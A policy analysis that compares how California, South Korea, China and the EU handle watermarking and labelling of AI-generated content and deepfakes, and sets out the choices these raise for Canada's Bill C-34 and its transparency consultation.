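The platform duties begin on January 1, 2027. They apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. A messaging service counts if it lets people send content to more than 100 users at once.

Under AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), a large platform must check the content it distributes for provenance data. It must clearly show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera, and name the AI system or device. It must also let users inspect the data, but doesn't have to show them anyone's personal information. The Assembly approved the final version of the bill 78 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

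A platform also may not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures if it can technically avoid it. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's 2025 test removed the C2PA record from a Sora video. If they still do this to Californians' uploads in January, most will probably be breaking California law.

The duty has a large gap, because platforms need to deal only with provenance data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA metadata should qualify, but a company's private watermark might not unless it leads to a standard record. The duties also don't require platforms to look for fakes that have no provenance data, so Meta could comply in full and still show no notice on a deepfake that a scammer made with an unmarked model.

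From January 1, 2027, sites that let people download AI models also may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that fails to add the required marks. This partly addresses the problem of models that people run at home. Someone can still download a compliant model and switch the marking off, but models with the marking already removed will be harder to find.

California's rules for makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders take effect last. Devices first produced for sale in the state from January 1, 2028, must by default add a hidden record to what they capture. The record gives the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date. It does not have to include the user's name or location, which should reassure activists who film police at protests. Makers must comply only where this is technically feasible and follows widely adopted standards. It will take years for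 most people to own such a device.

California's duties take effect in a sensible order. AI companies start adding marks first, platforms then have marks to read, and hardware makers get the most time because new devices take years to design. Canada would start with platforms instead if it passed Bill C-34's labelling duty for social media services without any duty for AI companies. The marks that companies add for Europe and California would help, but Canadian platforms would depend on foreign law for them.

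#### Penalties and enforcement

Violators face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county lawyers can sue, but private individuals can't. If a court counted a platform's practice of stripping records as one violation a day, the penalty for all of January would be $155,000, a negligible amount for a large platform. If every stripped file counted, the penalty would be far higher. The Act doesn't make clear which count applies, and Canada could avoid this uncertainty by defining a violation.

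If a company that licenses its AI system to others knows that a particular licensee has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A licensee that gets a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the company must report it to the attorney general. But companies don't have to monitor their licensees, so they may not learn that the marks have been disabled.

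It is too early to judge enforcement. By early December 2026, the Act had been in force for four months and its rewritten rules for two. SB 1000 had also ended any lawsuit over conduct that the new rules allow.

However, the Act has already influenced the European code of practice. Three of the experts who led work on the code's marking section said California's law helped them define and negotiate it, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker. A company that marks its images for Europe should therefore have most of what it needs for California.

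### American rules on removal and elections

For sexual deepfakes, the United States requires removal rather than labels. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

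The victim doesn't need a court order, unlike a Canadian victim who relies on the 48-hour deletion rule in Bill C-16. Labelling the image wouldn't satisfy the duty, which is sensible after what happened with Grok. A platform with two days to act may remove lawful pictures without checking the request properly, and the Act gives the person who posted them no formal way to object.

A federal court blocked California's attempt to have election deepfakes removed or labelled. Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign advertisement in which Kamala Harris's cloned voice described her as a "diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it in July 2024. Two months later California passed AB 2839, which banned the distribution of certain deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls challenged both laws, and X and the video platform Rumble joined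 the challenge to AB 2655.

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The law restricted speech based on its content, so California had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect elections. He found that it hadn't, because the law covered much more than speech that causes a recognized legal harm, such as defamation, and because people could answer false political claims with speech of their own.

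AB 2839 allowed parody with a label, but the label's text had to be as large as the largest text in the video and stay on screen throughout. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. The judge considered this too great a burden on the satirist's message.

He struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. He therefore didn't need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. In June 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed both laws as blocked. Its list of blocked laws did not include a third law, which requires campaigns to disclose AI-altered material in their own advertisements.

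These rulings don't bind Canadian courts, and Canada has no domestic law as broad as Section 230. The Charter also gives governments more room to justify limits on expression than the First Amendment does. But a Canadian satirist would have the same practical objection to a label that hides the joke, so if regulations under Bill C-34 set a minimum label size, it should be tested on a phone screen.

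California has since updated its civil and criminal protections for people's likenesses to deal with deepfakes, through bills signed on September 30, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* (2026), a US government guide for exporters. The law has several English names, including the title of the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

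South Korea's Act covers businesses that develop AI or provide products and services that use it. It also applies to companies outside the country (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026), so a Toronto company with customers in Seoul may have to comply. It doesn't bind users, whom the Korean law firm Shin & Kim describes as those who receive AI products or services. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake with another company's app would usually be a user, so it wouldn't have to disclose the deepfake under the Act, although it would have to tell viewers in the European Union.

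#### Two ways to label

Article 31 requires companies to indicate that generative AI made their system's output, including text. According to Shin & Kim, they can use either a label that people can perceive or a machine-readable mark accompanied by a notice, such as a text or voice message.

With the machine-readable option, the notice goes to the person using the AI system, who presumably already knows that AI made the content. For example, if someone asks an app for a picture of a cartoon dragon, the app can hide a mark in the file and display a message saying that AI made the picture. If that person posts the picture online, nobody else sees a notice unless the platform reads the mark, and the Act's labelling rules don't require platforms to do so.

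The rule is stricter for deepfakes. Sounds, images and videos that are hard to tell from reality need a notice that people can clearly recognize, according to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* Artistic and creative works can carry the notice in a form that doesn't interfere with enjoyment of them.

The condo seller's photo of a furnished living room would probably need a clear notice, since the sofa is supposed to look real. If he crops out the notice before posting the photo, the Act has no penalty for him. Korea's Act therefore leaves out the people who post fakes and the platforms that show them. This is a serious weakness because the worst deepfakes come from people who want to deceive.

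The science ministry published compliance guidelines after companies complained that the law and the decree were hard to apply. The guidelines treat content that stays inside a service differently from content that people share elsewhere. A notice on a chatbot's screen can be enough for a picture that never leaves the chat, but the picture needs its own label or mark once someone downloads it. This distinction is useful for Canada because the next person who receives the file won't see the notice on the app's screen.

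#### Duties now, fines later

South Korea's ministry said it had kept obligations and sanctions to a minimum to promote the industry, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Under the Act, the ministry can order a company to correct a labelling violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $30,000 Canadian), far below the European maximum.

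Companies don't face even those fines yet. The government promised a one-year grace period with guidance instead of penalties, according to *South Korea’s Revised AI Basic Act to Take Effect January 22*, an article by the AI auditing company BABL AI. That period ends in January 2027, so the law's first months can't show whether fines make companies comply.

Canada could use the same grace period to introduce a marking duty soon without punishing small companies for early mistakes. The duty would be law from the start, and officials could learn which instructions confuse people before fining anyone. But a year's grace for everyone would include companies that have little need for it, such as Google, which already marks its images. A shorter period for large companies would be fairer, and the eventual fines would have to be much higher than Korea's to matter to them.

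### China

China has the most complete system of the three. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, that sets out the technical details. The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies.

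Chinese law distinguishes explicit labels, which are notices that people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are marks in the file's data.

#### What AI companies add

Companies must put an implicit label in the metadata of every file their systems generate. The label contains a statement that the content is AI-generated, the company's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them, so people can easily get around the system by taking a screenshot, which doesn't copy the metadata.

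Explicit labels are compulsory only where AI could confuse or mislead the public, for example with cloned voices, swapped faces, realistic scenes or text that imitates a human writer. The standard is very specific about how they should look and sound:

- A label on an image must contain the term for AI and a word such as "generated", in characters at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side. On a picture of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels, they must be at least 50 pixels high.
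- A video must show its label at the start for at least two seconds.
- An audio clip can use a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

The Morse code is a clever way to mark a song without interrupting it with speech, but it will help only listeners who know what it means.

A user can ask for a copy without the explicit label. The company may provide one if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file.

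#### What platforms check

Platforms have to check the metadata of the files people post and then choose one of three notices.

| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| No implicit label or declaration, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

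The platform then adds its name or code, the result and another reference number to the metadata, so the next platform can read them. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and platforms must give them a way to do so. App stores must ask whether an app offers AI generation and check its labelling before accepting it. The Measures also ban people from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from providing tools for others to do so.

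If the condo seller lived in Shanghai and asked his app for a clean copy of the living room photo, the app would record his request and leave the implicit label in the file. He would have to declare that he had used AI when he posted the photo. If he didn't, the platform should still find the implicit label and add a notice. He could avoid that by posting a screenshot, but the platform might still detect traces of AI and label the photo as suspected AI content.

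The three notices are the part most worth copying. A company's mark is much stronger evidence that a picture is artificial than a detector's result, and viewers should be able to tell which one the platform found. False alarms will still be a problem, though, because some people will probably read "suspected" as "fake".

#### A rule inside a system of censorship

The Measures set no fines of their own. They leave penalties to other Chinese laws, which the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), the police and other authorities enforce. In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration made labelling one target of a national campaign against AI misuse, but the campaign covered many other offences. The amount of content the campaign removed doesn't show whether labels helped anyone recognize a deepfake.

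The same authorities censor political speech. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. Chinese platforms must also verify their users' identities, so a reference number in a satirical picture could help the police find the person who made it. The Measures make this easier by directing companies to share labelling information and support efforts against crime, and criticizing the government can be a crime in China.

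The labels can work without any of that. Canada could require AI companies to add marks, platforms to preserve and read them, and both to leave out anything that identifies a user. California's law partly takes this approach, since it doesn't require platforms to display personal information, but it still requires a unique identifier in every mark.

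## What should have to be labelled, and by whom?

Any Canadian rule on labelling AI-generated content has to settle what must be labelled and who must label it. The two decisions affect each other, because whether a picture misleads people often depends on how someone presents it, for example in a caption. The company whose software made the picture usually doesn't see the caption, so a rule that covers only misleading content has to apply to somebody who can. The rule can apply to the software company if it covers all AI-generated content.

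### Five test cases

The Government of Canada describes its four borderline cases in only a sentence each, so they need some extra details before anyone can apply a law to them. Suppose that:

- A phone uses AI to brighten and sharpen a family photo before saving it.
- A journalist has a chatbot draft an article about a town council, then rewrites most of it, and her editor checks the facts.
- A designer who works for a real estate agency uses AI to remove the water stain from the condo photo.
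- A musician generates a backing track with AI, sings over it and releases the song.

A fifth case, which isn't borderline at all, is a scammer's AI-made video of Prime Minister Mark Carney promoting a fake investment.

The table shows which rules would cover each case. For Bill C-34, "yes" means only that the content fits the definition, because future regulations will specify which synthetic content a platform has to label.

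| Rule | Phone photo | Rewritten article | Condo photo | Song | Carney video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34: label | Doubtful, probably no | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Bill C-277: label | No | No | No | Doubtful, probably no | Yes |
| EU: hidden mark | No | Yes, on the draft | Yes | Yes, on the backing track | Yes |
| EU: visible notice | No | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| California: hidden mark | No | No | Yes | Yes, on the backing track | Yes |
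| China: hidden mark | Doubtful | Yes, on the draft | Yes | Yes, on the backing track | Yes |
| China: visible notice | Doubtful, probably no | Doubtful | Doubtful, probably yes | Doubtful | Yes |

The EU answers draw on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). These guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act.

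The phone photo is the easiest of the borderline cases. The Commission counts sharpening, lightening and red-eye removal as standard editing, and California exempts similar changes. Under Bill C-34, whether a brightened photo needs a label depends on whether it is still an authentic recording. Most people would say it is, but a short list of exempt edits in the regulations would remove the doubt.

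Bill C-34, Bill C-277 and California's law exclude text, so they don't cover the article. In the EU, the chatbot company has to mark the draft, though rewriting may remove the mark. The newspaper doesn't need a visible notice if it genuinely reviews the article. The European Commission expects it to check at least the facts, and a spelling check or a quick glance isn't enough. The newspaper would also lose the exemption if it used AI to make substantive changes after the editor had approved the article. In China, it is unclear how much rewriting would end the duty to label.

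Bill C-277 doesn't cover the condo photo because nobody is in it. In the EU, the photo closely matches one of the Commission's examples of a deepfake, an advertisement in which AI makes a product look better than it is. The Commission doesn't count an advertisement as a deepfake if it shows a real product against an AI-generated background and doesn't mislead people about the product. That gives the agency a decent argument that an added sofa needs no notice, but the argument doesn't apply to the stain, which is part of what the buyer is paying for.

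The song is the hardest case. If the backing track sounds like a live band, listeners may mistake it for an authentic recording, which could bring it under Bill C-34. A track that sounds like a synthesizer doesn't imitate a performance, so listeners can't mistake it for one. The Commission treats AI-generated music in the style of an existing artist as a deepfake that needs only a discreet disclosure. It is less clear how to treat a track that resembles no particular artist, because the Commission's idea of a deepfake includes people who don't exist but plausibly could.

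The House of Commons text of Bill C-277 covers a recording that is "created through the use of an artificial intelligence system" and uses an individual's voice. Read literally, that might make the song a deepfake of the musician, although she really sang it. A court would probably reject that reading, since AI didn't produce her voice. The bill's definition may also be too narrow. If someone used AI to cut the word "not" from a politician's real speech, the edited recording arguably wouldn't count, because the face and voice would still be her own.

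Every rule in the table covers the Carney video. The EU exempts private individuals from its disclosure duty, but most scammers would still have to label their deepfakes, because the Commission considers any activity that regularly makes someone money to be professional. It is much easier to write a definition that includes the worst deepfakes than to find someone who will act on it.

### How much editing is too much?

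In May 2024 Meta began labelling images "Made with AI" when it found standard signals of AI use in their metadata. Some editing programs added those signals when photographers used AI retouching tools, so Meta also labelled real photographs that they had only touched up. The metadata correctly recorded the use of AI, but a reader who sees "Made with AI" under a photo of a basketball game could reasonably conclude that the game never happened.

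Meta changed the wording of its label to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the label to a menu for images only edited with AI, but kept it in plain view for AI-generated images. It has also added material to help people interpret its labels, according to the Government of Canada.

The new wording stopped Meta from telling people that real photographs were artificial, although "AI info" is not very informative. Moving the notice worked less well. Meta had been labelling harmless edits too prominently, but it now risks hiding deceptive ones as well. A portrait with a blemish removed and a condo photo with a water stain removed are both AI-edited, so both now get a notice that hardly anyone will open.

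Both versions of the policy sorted images by how much of the work AI had done. The EU's test of whether an edit changes a picture's meaning would sort them better. The European Commission considers removing spots caused by a dirty lens standard editing, but says that removing a person or an object requires a mark if it changes the picture's meaning.

Software can't always determine whether an edit makes a picture a deepfake. The Commission suggests that removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor to do so, but warns that substantial background edits to a news photo may be different. A photo app can't reliably distinguish a tourist from a suspect leaving a crime scene, but the newspaper that publishes the picture should know which of them was erased.

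Canada could deal with this by using a broad rule for marks and a narrow one for visible notices. An app would mark a picture after any edit, such as adding or removing a person or object, unless the edit was on a short list of routine adjustments. Someone who can see how the picture is being used would then decide whether it needs a notice, which would avoid Meta's original mistake of turning every mark into a notice.

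A narrow rule for notices also has to specify who might be misled. The European Commission considers the foreseeable audience rather than an average viewer. If a company can foresee that children or older people will see a video, it may be a deepfake even if most adults would recognize it as fake. Canada has a good reason to use the same test, since several of the largest known losses to deepfake scams involved older people. The test would require notices on some jokes that most people understand, but the Commission excludes scenes that defy the laws of nature and could not mislead anyone, such as a dragon or an elephant driving a car.

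### One video, from the model to the viewer

Suppose a man in Calgary runs a Facebook page about extreme weather and wants more followers. He uses a video app made by a small Toronto company, which pays a large American developer for access to its video model. He asks the app for a video of flames crossing a highway outside Kamloops, British Columbia, and posts the result with the caption "Happening now". A woman in Kamloops sees it while deciding whether to leave home.

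The American developer knows that AI made the video, and it can add a hidden watermark before the file leaves its servers. But it doesn't know whether anyone will present the video as news. If only the developer has a duty, the video will carry a watermark that the woman can't see and that Facebook has no obligation to look for.

The Toronto company knows what its app does and can see what the man requested. It can keep the developer's watermark, add a provenance record and remind him to disclose that he used AI. It could also put a visible notice on every video, but he could crop it out. If only app companies have a duty, he can switch to an app that ignores Canadian law or run a model on his own computer.

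The man is the only one who knows both that AI made the video and that he is passing it off as real. He could disclose this in a few seconds for free. A duty to disclose that applied only to people in his position would work well for honest people who hadn't thought about it, but not for someone who is deliberately deceiving others.

Facebook knows what the caption says and how quickly the video is spreading, and it can show a notice to everyone who watches, but it doesn't know how the video was made unless it finds a mark or the man tells the truth. If only Facebook has a duty to label the video and the file has no mark, it has to rely on user reports, human reviewers or software that estimates whether the video is fake. The software will sometimes label genuine footage of a fire as fake, which could be more dangerous than missing the fake.

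The woman knows the least. She can check the official fire map, and she could try a public detector if she thought of it and had the time. Canada's current approach roughly leaves the job of spotting a fake to her.

### The case for putting the duty on developers

A few large developers supply the models behind many apps, so a labelling duty on them would cover a lot of content with relatively little enforcement. They can also mark a video as it is generated, before anyone has to guess whether AI made it.

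Plenty of misleading content comes from people like the man in Calgary, who want attention and use whatever app is convenient. A duty that got most of their videos marked would be worth having, even though a determined fraudster can avoid it by running a downloaded model without the marking step.

Researchers and volunteers who publish models for free would have more reason to complain, and the EU has a compromise for them. According to the European Commission, anyone who provides a free, open-source AI system that generates content has to comply with the marking duty, but someone who publishes only a component, such as a model, does not. The company that turns the model into an app has the duty instead. The Commission encourages developers to build marking into their models anyway, because that makes compliance easier for the companies that use them.

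That compromise protects hobbyists, but it lets a very large developer publish a video model that doesn't mark its output and leave the marking to its customers. Canada could require marking from developers above a certain size, whether they sell a finished product or only a model.

Marks don't have to expose developers' customers, though developers might also raise this objection. The European Commission takes the view that a mark should show how content was made, not who made it, so companies should not process information about the creator when marking content.

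### The case for putting it on deployers

A deployer, such as the Toronto app company, decides what its product does, so it knows whether a button brightens a photo or replaces a face. It can therefore apply a list of exempt edits more sensibly than the developer of a general-purpose model can. It also deals directly with Canadian customers, which makes it easier for a Canadian regulator to reach than an anonymous developer who posted a free model online.

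The main argument against this is the cost to small companies that can't build and test their own watermark. The Government of Canada doesn't estimate that cost in its chapter on AI-generated content.

European law doesn't excuse a company simply for being small. The European Commission interprets "technically feasible" as an objective standard that does not depend on a company's resources. It allows costs to be considered, but gives only narrow examples of lighter treatment, such as a car's navigation system or technical documents that stay inside a company.

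The Commission does allow a small app company to use the marking built into the developer's model or buy marking from a specialist, and to rely on someone else's detector. The Toronto company might then have to do little more than leave the developer's watermark alone. However, it remains legally responsible if the watermark doesn't meet the standard, which seems harsh for a firm that can't test it. Canada could treat a small company as compliant if it uses a recognized marking tool and doesn't interfere with it.

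The EU's separate disclosure duty applies to professional users of AI. In the condo case, that means the real estate agency, not the designer it employs. If the agency had ordered the picture from an outside studio and had no say in how the studio used AI, the studio would be responsible. This is a fair way to deal with businesses that have a reputation to protect, but it does not cover private individuals.

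### The case for putting it on platforms

In *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the Government of Canada argues that digital services "should be responsible for the risks they pose" because they design the algorithms that spread harmful content by amplifying and recommending it.

In practice, only a platform can show a notice to everyone who sees a fake, including one made abroad with a tool unknown to Canadian regulators. The largest platforms can also afford the work far more easily than a Toronto start-up can.

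Platforms can reply that the law would penalize them for not knowing something that only the uploader and the AI company know. Large fines would also encourage them to label too much, and photographers would have the same problem they had in 2024. These are serious objections to a duty to identify every fake, but weak ones to a duty to preserve the marks that files already have, read them and show people the result when it matters. If a platform fails to recognize a video because it ignored the mark, it can't blame the technology.

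Platforms could have a duty to review unmarked posts that users report or that are spreading unusually fast. They would still miss some fakes, but their reviewers would focus on the ones most people see.

Small platforms need some protection too, and Bill C-277 has none. Under the bill, a volunteer-run hockey forum in Moncton would need a process for identifying deepfakes and would have to keep records showing that it complied. If an incorporated service committed a violation, directors who had gone along with it could face penalties personally. Bill C-34 leaves the choice of regulated services for later, so the government could still exempt small forums. Some user threshold makes sense, though the one in California's platform rules, two million monthly users, would be too high for a country of Canada's size.

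None of these parties can do the whole job, but dividing it shouldn't be difficult. AI companies should mark content because they know where it came from. Platforms should preserve the marks and show notices because they have the audience. Businesses that publish realistic fakes should disclose them because they know what is true. The discussion paper's question about who "should be responsible" could lead people to pick one group, but several can share the responsibility.

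### Would foreign rules fill the gap in Bill C-34?

Bill C-34's labelling duty would apply only to social media services. Facebook might therefore have to label the Kamloops video, but no Canadian rule would prevent the American developer from leaving it unmarked or the Toronto company from removing any mark the developer had added.

Foreign law would help with the best-known AI systems, but their makers can limit a feature to places that require it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's automatic text watermark.

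The Toronto company is a harder case. If it sold the app in Europe, the EU would put the marking duty on the company, not on the American developer. If it sells only in Canada, the European Commission doesn't consider it covered just because a European sees one of its videos. California's law would apply if people there could use the app, unless the company limited the app to Canadians.

California's rule on licensees that disable the marks might still help if the American developer found out what the Toronto company was doing, but the developer has no duty to check.

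European rules on visible notices may apply more widely in Canada than the marking rules do. The European Commission considers that they cover a business outside the EU if it can foresee that Europeans will see its deepfake, for example because it posts on the open internet. If the man in Calgary regularly earns money from his page, he might have to show European viewers a notice on his deepfake of a fire in British Columbia, though it seems very unlikely that a European regulator would pursue him. A Vancouver advertising agency with clients in France has more reason to take the rule seriously.

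Foreign rules would probably give Canadian platforms many of the marks they need, but they would provide the least coverage for apps made and sold in Canada, where Canadian law could do the most. Canada would also have no say if Europe or California weakened its rules, as California did when it dropped visible labels in September 2026. A Canadian regulator that suspected a company of leaving its content unmarked would have no Canadian marking rule to enforce.

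Parliament could close part of the gap by amending Bill C-34. The bill already regulates AI chatbots as well as social media, so requiring chatbots to mark the pictures or video they generate would be a fairly small extension. MediaPolicy.ca describes the bill as "primed for amendments", although a committee generally can't extend a bill beyond the scope the House has approved. A duty for photo and video apps that have no chatbot might need a separate law.

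Geist reports that one MP who supports the bill defended leaving dozens of issues to regulations, claiming that a bill addressing them all would be 1,500 pages long. A marking duty would need far less text. Parliament could require companies that offer AI image, audio or video tools to Canadians to mark what those tools produce, and leave the technical standard and the list of exempt edits to regulations.

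## What have respondents, MPs and experts told the government?

MPs, lawyers and digital rights advocates have told the government that people should be able to recognize AI-generated content, but they disagree about how much of it needs a label. The House of Commons heritage committee wants a visible label on all of it. The Canadian Bar Association wants one only where people would otherwise think the content is authentic. OpenMedia, a group that campaigns for an open internet, supports labels and watermarks but says they are not enough on their own. The Bar Association and OpenMedia were responding to the consultation, which opened three months after the committee reported.

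### The heritage committee: label everything

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage studied AI's effects on the creative industries, not fraud or elections. It heard 43 witnesses over seven meetings in October and November 2025. Its report, *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026), makes 13 recommendations, two of which concern labelling.

The committee's first recommendation is that "all fully synthetic or AI-generated content" should carry a standard label that the public can see and understand. Platforms, broadcasters, public institutions and cultural organizations would have to comply, and guidelines would divide the work among producers, broadcasters and technical intermediaries. The second recommendation is to label content that people make with AI's help, using metadata, watermarks or other robust techniques. These labels should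 distinguish works that AI generated entirely from works that people and AI made together.

The committee's plan goes much further than Bill C-34, which covers only realistic audio and images on social media. It would require a museum to label an exhibit panel written by a chatbot, and a broadcaster to label the minister's video of the CN Tower taking off. Read literally, the second recommendation could even cover a phone photo brightened by AI, because the committee doesn't specify how much AI involvement would require a label.

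It does ask the government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence to work out a similar threshold for copyright, namely how much human involvement an AI-assisted work needs to qualify. The two thresholds could interfere with each other. If a musician labelled her song as mostly made by AI, someone could use the label to dispute her copyright, so she would have a reason to understate AI's role.

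#### Protecting artists as well as audiences

The committee wants AI content labelled to maintain public trust, help people make informed choices and protect the value of human creative work. Testimony strongly influenced the last reason. Karadeglija (2026) reported for The Canadian Press, in *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says*, that most of the testimony expressed "profound concerns" about the future of the creative sector.

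Researcher Dave Anctil told MPs about the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose music has been played millions of times on Spotify. Véronique Guèvremont said that AI generates more than 10% of the new tracks on some music platforms each day. She cited a forecast from an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies that creators could lose 24% of their revenue by 2028 as AI output replaces human work.

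Many fans of the Velvet Sundown would probably want to know that the band doesn't exist, even if they like the songs and have lost no money. This is a better argument for broad labelling than the discussion paper's account of scams, because it doesn't depend on a harmful lie. Bill C-34 might not help these listeners, since Spotify is mainly a streaming service rather than a social network.

It is less clear that labels would protect musicians' incomes. The forecast doesn't show how many listeners would choose human musicians if they saw a label. Guèvremont also told the committee that platforms promote their own AI-generated content to reduce their copyright payments. They could keep doing this if the songs were labelled.

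#### Disagreement within the report

The committee also recommends that the government "regulate the harmful outcomes of AI, not the technology itself". That is hard to reconcile with labelling everything AI generates, since most of it harms nobody. The committee could reply that the harm is cumulative, because each AI song does little damage but thousands a day crowd out human musicians. Even so, a government focused on harmful outcomes would probably start with a narrower labelling rule.

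No party attached a dissenting opinion to the report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, though the Conservatives added a supplementary one. Some witnesses had warned that sweeping rules could stifle innovation. The committee requested a formal government response, but the government doesn't have to adopt any of the recommendations.

The same committee is now studying Bill C-34, so its members could bring it closer to their own recommendation, at least for social media.

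### The Canadian Bar Association: label what people would take for real

The Canadian Bar Association's recommendations come from its sections on privacy and access law and on intellectual property law. CBA National, the association's magazine, summarized them on October 22. The association would require people to disclose AI's role only if they show the result "in a context where it would reasonably be taken as authentic". They would not have to disclose AI help that left the work's meaning unchanged.

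The word "context" makes this test different from the one in Bill C-34, which is whether people are likely to mistake the content for an authentic recording. Suppose the condo seller's agent posts the furnished living room under the heading "Digitally furnished to show how the room could look". Nobody would reasonably think the sofa was real, so the bar association's test arguably wouldn't require any further disclosure. The test would require disclosure if the agent posted the same picture without the heading.

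Unlike Bill C-34, the association's test also doesn't seem limited to images and sound. A restaurant review written by a chatbot but posted as a customer's own experience would meet it.

This is how the two approaches would probably treat some familiar examples.

| Content | Heritage committee | Canadian Bar Association |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the CN Tower taking off | Label | No label |
| Family photo that a phone brightened with AI | Possibly a label | No label |
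| Article drafted with AI, then rewritten by a journalist | Label for AI-assisted work | Probably no label |
| Condo photo with the water stain removed | Label for AI-assisted work | Label |
| Song by a fake band | Label | Probably a label |
| Chatbot's review posted as a customer's own | Label | Label |

They agree on the cases where someone is likely to be misled. The committee would also label jokes, touched-up photos and a lot of ordinary writing, and those labels are the most likely to make people stop paying attention.

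The bar association's approach is better for visible notices but harder to administer, because somebody has to look at the caption, the account and the likely viewers, then decide what a reasonable person would believe. A platform can do that for a video watched by millions, but it can't do it carefully for every upload.

The association also recommends tiered labels instead of a single "contains AI" tag. The committee similarly wants to separate fully generated works from those made by people and AI together. Tiers could have prevented some of Meta's trouble with retouched photographs, but a tier based on how much work AI did wouldn't show whether the missing water stain matters to a buyer. The tier also has to appear in the first notice people see, because hardly anyone clicks for more detail.

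### OpenMedia: labels, and rules behind them

OpenMedia (2026) submitted its comments on September 23, the day the consultation closed. It describes labelling as one of the most direct ways to deal with content of uncertain origin. It wants visible and hidden watermarks together with provenance metadata, and standard icons and categories to reduce inaccurate labels.

Canada could use the European Union's free icon. A well-designed icon makes labels easier to understand but not more accurate, because a detector can still mistake a real photo for a fake.

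OpenMedia also wants the government to promote C2PA for content that AI didn't make, and to support independent local journalism. A voluntary standard works better for this content than for marking deepfakes, because honest publishers want to cooperate.

In addition to labels, OpenMedia proposes rules that get stricter as the risk increases, including bans on clearly harmful and manipulative AI behaviour. This is the right emphasis for scams and sexual deepfakes, because disclosure did little to help the victims described earlier. OpenMedia is less specific about what the bans would cover.

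OpenMedia is also worried about who would enforce the rules. It objects to the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission proposed in Bill C-36, the government's bill to reform private-sector privacy law. OpenMedia says the commission would have a conflict of interest because it would sit within a ministry whose main interest is promoting investment in AI. Independence would also matter for enforcing a marking duty, since the regulator might have to tell a company whose investment the government wants that its watermark doesn't work.

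### Performers and authors

Creators want more than labels. In its May *Written Submission for the Pre-Budget Consultations* (2026), the performers' union ACTRA (Alliance of Canadian Cinema, Television and Radio Artists) asked for a standalone federal AI law to protect performers' audiovisual rights. ACTRA also lists a September submission to the transparency consultation among its policy work.

If a studio uses an AI copy of an actor's face without asking her, a label informs the audience, but the actor has still lost the job and control over her image. A right over the use of her image could let her refuse or demand payment. The government could grant performers such rights without deciding how much AI involvement should require a label.

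A witness from the book trade took a position closer to the heritage committee's, telling a Senate of Canada committee that all AI-generated content should be clearly identified when it is made public. The witness also described large numbers of fake books that exploit the popularity of real bestsellers. Because sellers don't label these books honestly, authors' groups in the United States and Britain have started certifying books written by humans.

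That reverses the usual approach, and it may work better for books because novelists have every reason to apply for a certificate, while the publisher of a fake bestseller has no reason to admit anything. But somebody has to check the novelist's claim, and readers might start to suspect good books whose authors never applied.

Before the consultation, federal regulators discussed the cultural effects of synthetic media in a 2025 joint paper, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada posted on its website. The broadcasting regulator said that synthetic media tools could cut costs for Canadian creators and make content more accessible, but it still considered transparency necessary to support the creative industries.

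At a Commons committee, the Conservative MP Michael Cooper cited a report by a member of the government's AI task force that also called for visible labels, metadata and watermarks, according to openparliament.ca. He asked a witness whether they would support the same measures.

### Would labels increase trust?

Evan Solomon, the minister in charge of the consultation, linked transparency to the spread of AI in the Government of Canada's announcement, saying "AI adoption moves at the speed of trust." Geist also links a lack of transparency to lower public trust, and calls transparency the most practical and broadly supported foundation for AI regulation.

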